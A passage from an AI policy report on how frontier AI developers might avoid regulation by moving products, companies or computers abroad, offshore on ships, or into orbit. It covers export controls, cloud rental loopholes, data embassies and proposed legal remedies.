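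These cases are famous partly because something went wrong, and a haven that quietly succeeded is less likely to end up in court or be studied by law professors. Several small countries have sold corporate secrecy and low taxes for decades, so the high failure rate here shouldn't be taken as typical.

### Whether AI companies leave

AI companies have often released products late in the EU, but the best-known delays ended within two years.

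| Product | First release | EU release | Reason for the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | Questions from Ireland's data-protection regulator |
| Anthropic's Claude website | July 2023 | May 2024 | No specific law cited |
| Meta's AI assistant | September 2023 | March 2025 | Dispute over training on Europeans' posts |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | EU competition rules for large platforms |
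| OpenAI's Sora video generator | December 2024 | February 2025 | No specific law cited |

All five products had reached Europe before the AI Act's duties for model providers began in August 2025. When the companies named a law, it concerned personal data or competition, not dangerous capabilities. Meta's refusal to license its Llama 3.2 image models to Europeans also followed a dispute over data. The delays are evidence that companies will hold back a product from a strict market, but the companies moved nothing out of Europe and kept selling there.

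Threats to leave have been more common than departures. OpenAI announced an office in Dublin four months after its chief executive talked of leaving the EU. In 2024 it warned that SB 1047, a California bill stricter than the later SB 53, could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, so the warning was never tested. No frontier developer is known to have moved its head office or its training because of SB 53 or the AI Act. But SB 53 is a mild law, so this doesn't show that companies would stay under a strict one.

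To study why organizations abandon AI systems, Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, searched a public database of 2,109 AI incidents and controversies and found 91 cases of abandonment. Legal or regulatory concerns contributed to 38 of them according to the paper's text, or 37 according to a table. Ethical concerns contributed to 81, and most cases had several causes. They also surveyed practitioners, who described 12 abandoned projects and five that they thought their organizations should have abandoned. Law was a factor in only one of these 17 projects, while technical problems during development affected 14.

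The two sets differ because the database collects public scandals, and 85% of its abandoned systems were already in use. The survey collected quieter failures, many of them before release, but from only 28 practitioners. Neither set is about frontier developers. The study also can't show how often companies relocate. It mentions "regulatory flight", a decision not to develop a technology in a strictly regulated region, as an idea from earlier literature. It generally excluded cases in which a company stopped a system in one place and continued elsewhere, because the company had not abandoned the system. One example is Uber's self-driving cars, which stopped in Tempe, Arizona, and later continued in Pittsburgh.

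Uber's earlier move to Arizona is the clearest documented case of an AI company relocating to avoid a rule. In December 2016 it put self-driving cars on the streets of San Francisco without the state's $150 testing permit, which would have required it to report crashes and the times when a human driver had to take over. Uber argued that the cars weren't autonomous because a driver sat behind the wheel. California revoked the registrations of 16 cars, and Uber trucked them to Arizona, which required no such permit and whose governor welcomed them. Fifteen months later one of Uber's cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, and the governor suspended Uber's tests.

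Uber moved some cars but not its company, and it got a California permit within three months. Ordinary law still applied in Arizona, where prosecutors charged the driver but not Uber. Arizona could have closed the gap before the crash by requiring the same reports as California. A permit might not have prevented the crash, but officials would have had regular reports on how often the drivers had to intervene.

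Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025. Reports linked the move mainly to American limits on investment in Chinese AI and on chip sales, which were aimed at the company's nationality, rather than to safety rules. After Meta agreed to buy Manus that December, Chinese officials opened a review of the deal, still claiming authority over the company after it had left.

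### When the people harmed are not customers

Earlier offshore havens earned their money from transactions with gamblers, traders and shippers, which those customers' governments could try to block. But AI can harm people who have never bought anything from its developer, as when an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian, in 2018.

Clearview AI, an American company, shows how this weakens enforcement. It built a facial-recognition database from billions of photographs on the internet, including photographs of Europeans, and sells searches mainly to American police. Regulators in France, Italy and Greece each fined it €20 million in 2022, and the Dutch regulator fined it €30.5 million in 2024. As of late 2025 it had apparently paid none of the fines. The company has no office or customers in the EU, so regulators had no sales to stop. Sweden had more success fining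 its own police for searching the database. The strongest remaining control was American law. In 2022 Clearview settled a suit under Illinois's biometric privacy act by agreeing to stop selling its database to most private companies in the United States.

Criminals who use a model themselves would be even harder to reach because, unlike Clearview, they wouldn't need American customers. Ransomware gangs, which lock a victim's files and demand payment, already work this way. The American government says one of them, LockBit, took at least $500 million from more than 2,500 victims in about 120 countries. Police from ten countries seized its servers in February 2024, and in May American prosecutors charged its alleged leader, Dmitry Khoroshev, a Russian. Russia doesn't extradite its citizens, and he remained free. Foreign police could disrupt the group and freeze some of its money, but only the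 Russian government could have arrested him at home.

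## Data centers abroad, at sea and in orbit

A developer that can't easily move its company abroad might still move its computers to a data center in the Gulf or Southeast Asia, onto a ship, or into orbit. Most frontier AI rules would still apply because they are tied to the company or its sales, and American export rules would still apply to the chips. Moving the computers matters most for a company with no other tie to a jurisdiction with a frontier AI law.

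### Who owns and hosts the computers

The American share of the world's AI computing depends on what one counts. The three-quarters share cited earlier comes from the research group Epoch AI, whose 2025 dataset of large AI clusters covers only an estimated 10–20% of the world total. In that dataset, companies hold about 80% of the computing, up from 40% in 2019, and governments and universities hold most of the rest. Synergy Research Group, a market analyst, gives a lower American share, 54%, because it counts the capacity of all big data centers, including those that handle email and video.

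Chips for rent are spread more widely. Gomes cites a 2024 count in which China and the United States together hosted 49 public cloud regions with AI chips, and all other countries hosted 52. A region with a few hundred chips counts as much as one with 100,000, so the count is a better guide to where someone can run a model than to where someone could train one.

A data center's location also doesn't show who controls it. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) searched 193 countries outside the United States and found 775 existing and planned data center projects in 123 of them, worth $360 billion in total. They asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, the same question about each country, checked the sources by hand, and searched again where the tool found nothing. The search ended in the third quarter of 2024.

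The researchers counted a company as an operator if it ran the data center or provided cloud services there, and assigned its nationality by where it was headquartered. They counted well-known providers such as Amazon, Microsoft and Huawei by default, unless a manual check showed that the company had supplied only money or hardware. Few projects publish how many chips they have, so the researchers weighted each project by its reported investment.

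| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Other company from the host country | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign company | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Unknown | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American companies ran fewer than one in five projects but accounted for nearly half the investment, because their projects were more expensive. Richardson and colleagues added the 54% of capacity inside the United States to 48% of the remaining 46%, and concluded that the US government could claim some authority over about 76% of the world's compute.

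That figure could be too low or too high. If the projects with unknown operators had the same mix of operators as the others, American companies would run about 75% of foreign investment and the total would rise to 88%. But China publishes little about its data centers. If China held 15 of the 46 percentage points and American companies ran none of that, the total would fall to about 69%, which is still an American majority.

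The dataset has other weaknesses. The standard question to Perplexity mentioned "partnerships with large companies", which may have favored projects that involve large American companies. The default list of operators includes Equinix, which mostly rents space and power to customers who bring their own servers, so it may know little about what they run. The reported share of investment operated by foreign companies, about 53%, includes Chinese companies operating in China and falls to about 49% without them. The data also predate the largest Gulf projects, such as the five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi that the American and Emirati governments announced in May 2025.

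### What Washington could ask of American operators

International law lets a government regulate its own companies abroad. Congress could therefore order American cloud providers to keep records of large training runs in their foreign data centers, check what AI companies report about their use of compute, and cut off a customer that broke a safety rule. Congress did something similar for data in 2018, when it passed the CLOUD Act after Microsoft had refused to give prosecutors emails from a server in Ireland. The act makes American providers hand over data they control wherever they store it.

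The host country's law also applies inside the data center, so Richardson and colleagues expect that Washington would have to negotiate. Washington also hasn't used most of this power. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making American cloud providers verify their foreign customers and report when one trained a powerful model, but it hadn't finished the rule when President Biden left office. Reviving the rule would be the most direct way to learn about frontier training on rented American machines abroad.

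The rule wouldn't cover data centers that other companies run. The study found more than $10 billion of projects with no known American or Chinese operator in countries such as India, Taiwan, South Korea and South Africa. Those countries can write their own rules. South Korea's AI law, which took effect in January 2026, puts safety duties on developers of models trained with at least 10^26 operations.

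Some data center projects abroad also run into problems after they are announced. About 12% of the projects in the study had reported delays, cancellations or trouble finding customers, and in Malaysia the figure was 30%.

### Controls that follow the chips

American export rules cover chips that foreign factories make with American technology, including Nvidia processors made in Taiwan. A seller needs a license to send advanced AI chips to China or to sell them to a company headquartered there, even if the chips are delivered to another country. The rules also cover later transfers, so a data center in Dubai can't legally pass its chips on to a buyer in Shenzhen without permission.

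A January 2026 rule relaxed US controls on some chips. The Commerce Department now considers licenses to export Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, while Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remain off limits. By November the department had approved exports of 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies, which had sought 3.4 million, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). The technology company Tencent alone got approval for 150,000. At the speed assumed earlier, Tencent's chips could finish a 10^26-operation training run in about 19 days.

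Approval doesn't mean the chips were delivered, and nobody has published how many arrived. Nvidia has stopped selling H200s under these licenses, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), which is based partly on Bloomberg's reporting.

Congress is now trying to put the limits into the annual defense bill. A text that House Republicans published on 8 December would cap shipments of the covered chips to China and Macau at half the volume that goes to users in the United States, according to *В США ужесточат ограничения на экспорт чипов в Китай* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti. The text would also require the Commerce Department to refuse every license to send the most advanced chips to companies in China, Russia, Iran and other "countries of concern".

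These terms resemble the AI OVERWATCH Act, which Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, got into the Senate's version in July. *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) explains that the ban on the most advanced chips would last 18 months, so it would lapse in mid-2028 if the bill became law this month. Congressional leaders had also agreed to add the Chip Security Act, which would make the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips abroad. The MATCH Act, which covers chipmaking equipment, may be postponed, according to *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (IO+, 2026).

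### Renting what a company can't buy

A Chinese company that can't buy Blackwell chips may be able to rent them over the internet. According to the trade-law post *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (2026), cloud providers have worked for nearly twenty years on the understanding that selling computing power isn't an export. In 2025 a Shanghai company, INF Tech, arranged to use about 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian telecom company's data center. The chips belonged to a non-Chinese company outside China, so the ordinary license rule didn't block the deal.

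The existing rules do cover some rentals. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned that a provider may need a license if it knows that a Chinese customer will train a model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A provider that doesn't ask what its customers are doing will rarely know this.

The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department require a license for renting controlled chips, as it does for buying them. The House passed it in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. The Senate's version covers users from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Its sponsor, Senator McCormick, gives the example of a Chinese firm renting a cluster in an overseas data center (Office of Senator McCormick, 2025). The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, supports the bill but considers its definition of cloud infrastructure too narrow (IAPS, *Remote Access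 Security Act (RASA)*). For example, a customer that paid a provider to do the training might argue that it had bought a service rather than rented servers.

The defense bill may settle part of this. The provision in Banks's July summary would only have required the Commerce Department to certify, before licensing less advanced chips, that the exports wouldn't help unauthorized users get remote access. Faisal describes a stronger clause, backed by McCormick, that directly targets Chinese firms' use of chips in overseas data centers. On the day the House text appeared, Senator Tom Cotton wrote to the treasury secretary about a similar loophole involving data centers inside the United States (CBS News, *Cotton presses Bessent to close U.S. data center loophole for Chinese firms*, 2026). He argued that the safeguards shouldn't depend on where a data center is.

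A weaker proposal, the Cloud Security Act, which two House members introduced in June, would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. According to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026), one sponsor, Representative Josh Gottheimer, said that adversaries were "simply renting what they can't buy". Voluntary reports might expose a careless customer, but a provider that earns $100 million a year from a suspicious customer has a good reason not to report it.

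These bills sort customers by nationality, so none of them would make models safer by itself. Suppose a German company rents 30,000 Blackwell chips in Abu Dhabi, trains a model that can design pathogens, and keeps it for its own staff there. Export controls probably allow this, and the EU's AI Act probably doesn't cover it unless the company uses the model or its output in Europe. The United Arab Emirates could regulate the company because the data center is on its land. The US government could too, by attaching conditions to chip exports. In November 2025 it approved up to 35,000 top Nvidia chips each for G42, an Abu Dhabi company, and Humain, a Saudi one, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements. Such conditions could also require buyers to report any loss of control over a model that runs on the chips.

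Faisal reports that Nvidia will also require specialized cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for American government audits. The software would help find a missing chip, but it wouldn't show whether the model running on it was dangerous.

### Data embassies

A host country can also agree to let foreign law govern a data center on its land. The best-known example is Estonia's data embassy in Luxembourg, which Estonia set up after cyberattacks in 2007 made it worry about losing its government records. It holds copies of state databases under a 2017 agreement that protects the servers much as diplomatic law protects an embassy. Luxembourg can't enter the premises or search the servers without Estonia's permission.

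In April 2025, Saudi Arabia's communications regulator proposed extending the idea to commercial customers in a draft Global AI Hub Law, which set out three kinds of hub. In a private hub, a foreign government would run a data center for its own use, under its own law and an agreement with Saudi Arabia. In an extended hub, an approved company would run the center under the foreign government's law, also by agreement between the two states. In a virtual hub, a company would serve customers directly, and their content would fall under the law of a foreign state designated by the Saudi cabinet. Saudi authorities would help enforce orders from that state's courts.

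Under the draft law, Saudi Arabia would keep its right to protect its sovereignty and security and could end a hub's special status. Public consultation closed in May 2025, and the law was still a draft at the end of that year.

Other governments have adopted parts of the same approach. Since 2018, Bahrain has let foreign customers of its data centers keep their data under their home country's law. India announced in 2023 that it would host data embassies in GIFT City, a financial zone in Gujarat. France and the United Arab Emirates agreed in February 2025 to set up "virtual data embassies" as part of a plan for AI data centers. These schemes mainly protect data from the host government, and none sets rules for frontier models.

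Whether a data embassy closes a gap depends on which foreign law applies there. If Larkspur, the San Francisco developer from the earlier examples, moved its chips to a virtual hub under American law, SB 53 would still apply because the company itself would not have moved. But if a Riyadh start-up trained a model in that hub for its own use, California would have no connection with the company, and Congress has passed no frontier AI statute that could apply instead. Saudi Arabia would have given up some of its own power over the hub, which could leave an oversight gap. A hub under French law would help little more, because the model would never reach the European market.

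The same design could reduce a gap once a model was on sale, because a host that had promised to carry out French orders could quickly shut off a dangerous service. Saudi Arabia could get this benefit without the gap a broader waiver would create if it waived only its law on the privacy of customers' data and kept the power to inspect models and require incident reports.

### Ships

Article 92 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea puts a ship on the high seas mainly under the law of its flag state. Article 94 makes that state responsible for matters such as seaworthiness and the crew's training, but doesn't mention computing. A developer could therefore look for a flag state with no AI rules.

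Countries have more control over a platform that stays in one place. From the edge of its territorial waters out to 200 nautical miles, a country has jurisdiction under Article 60 over artificial islands and structures used for economic purposes. A data center moored 100 miles off Portugal would therefore need Portugal's permission. The United States hasn't joined the convention but accepts most of these rules as customary law.

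The most famous AI ship was an art project by Sterling Crispin, an American artist. In October 2023, as President Biden issued his order on AI, Crispin's fictional company Del Complex announced the BlueSea Frontier Compute Cluster, a barge in international waters with more than 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips and its own armed guards. The company claimed the barge was a sovereign state beyond the reach of regulators, and some news sites reported it as real. A real barge would not become a country by leaving port, and if it flew no flag, any country's warship could board it under Article 110 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. Its 10,000 chips would also have needed over nine months for a training run of 10^26 operations.

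A real ship could do the job faster. The 30,000 chips in the earlier example would draw roughly 40 megawatts, including cooling. Ship engines would burn about 190 tons of fuel a day to supply that, or 18,000 tons over three months. At $600 a ton, the fuel would cost about $11 million, compared with about $900 million for the chips. The sea provides plenty of cooling water, and technicians can live on board. The hard parts are getting a license for the chips and persuading an insurer to cover them.

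Companies are building floating data centers to get cheap space and cooling, not to come under a different legal system. Nautilus, an American company, opened one on a barge in Stockton, California. In 2025 the Japanese shipping company Mitsui O.S.K. Lines and Kinetics, a Turkish-owned energy company, announced a plan to convert a ship into a data center of 20 to 73 megawatts, to open in 2027. It would sit in port and take electricity from a neighboring power ship, the local grid or other sources. A data center in port is fully subject to the port country's law.

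The same treaty suggests a remedy for a data center that really stayed at sea. Article 109, a response to pirate radio, lets any country that receives an illegal broadcast from the high seas arrest and prosecute the broadcasters. It covers only radio and television programs for the public, but a new agreement could give countries the same right over an AI service that reached their residents from a ship. The owner's home country wouldn't need a new agreement, since it can already regulate its own companies at sea.

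### Orbit

Jurisdiction is harder to avoid under space law than under the law of the sea. Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes governments responsible for their companies' activities in space and requires "authorization and continuing supervision" of those activities. Under Article VIII, the country that registers a satellite keeps jurisdiction and control over it. When several countries take part in a launch, they jointly decide which one registers the satellite. At least one government is therefore responsible for every satellite launched by a member country.

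Governments with jurisdiction over satellites haven't used it to regulate AI on board. An American operator needs a launch license from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and a radio license from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). The FAA can review a payload for safety and national security, but a company can upload a model after launch. A country could close the gap by making its space license cover the models an operator runs and requiring the same incident reports as on land. Otherwise, companies might pick the country with the easiest license, as shipowners did when registering ships. Launching countries are liable for damage their satellites cause on the ground, but this liability covers falling debris, not a cyberattack by a model on board.

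Orbital data centers exist but are tiny. In November 2025 the American start-up Starcloud launched a 60-kilogram satellite with one H100 chip, which it used to run a small open-weight Google model and train a toy model. Six months earlier, a Chinese company and a state-backed laboratory had launched 12 computing satellites with a combined capacity roughly equal to two or three H100s. Companies have far larger plans. Google intends to launch two prototype satellites with its own AI chips by early 2027 and has studied clusters of 81. In January 2026 SpaceX asked the FCC for permission to launch up to a million satellites as data centers.

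A satellite in the right orbit has sunlight almost all the time, but space has no air or water to carry heat away, so the satellite must radiate its heat through large panels. A 40-megawatt cluster would need roughly 130,000 square meters of solar panels (about 18 soccer fields) and another 60,000 square meters of radiators. If each chip needed its own satellite like Starcloud's, 30,000 satellites would weigh 1,800 tons and cost about $2.7 billion to launch at $1,500 a kilogram. Larger satellites would need much less weight per chip. Google thinks launch prices would have to fall to about $200 a kilogram, which could happen by the mid-2030s, for the cost to be comparable with energy costs on land.

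Repairs are an even bigger obstacle to training. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, unexpected failures interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. On land a technician replaces the broken part, but the operator of an orbital data center would have to launch many spare chips and work around the dead ones.

| | Land site abroad | Ship on the high seas | Orbit |
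|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Grid or local gas | Its own engines, with regular refueling | Near-constant sunlight, but huge panels |
| Cooling | Air or water | Seawater | Large radiators |
| Repair | Technicians on site | Technicians on board | Almost none |
| New chips | By truck or plane | By supply ship | By rocket |
| Training a frontier model | Practical | Possible, but pointless for most companies | Not practical yet |
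| Serving a finished model | Practical | Practical at small scale | One small model so far |
| Main local authority | Host country | Flag state | State of registry |

Serving a model is much easier than training one, because the chips don't all have to work together and text takes little bandwidth. A ship could generate a million words a second and send the plain text over a satellite link of about 50 megabits a second. But, like HavenCo on Sealand, it would depend on customers, payment companies and network providers on land.

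Someone with no customers doesn't need a data center at sea or in orbit. One server with eight chips can run a large open-weight model on about 10 kilowatts, roughly what four electric kettles use, and it fits in a rented room. The country it is in has full authority over it but would rarely know it was there. Location tracking could help find the server if its chips were new enough to have it. Governments could also require chip sellers and cloud companies to record who has such machines, as many already require of explosives dealers.
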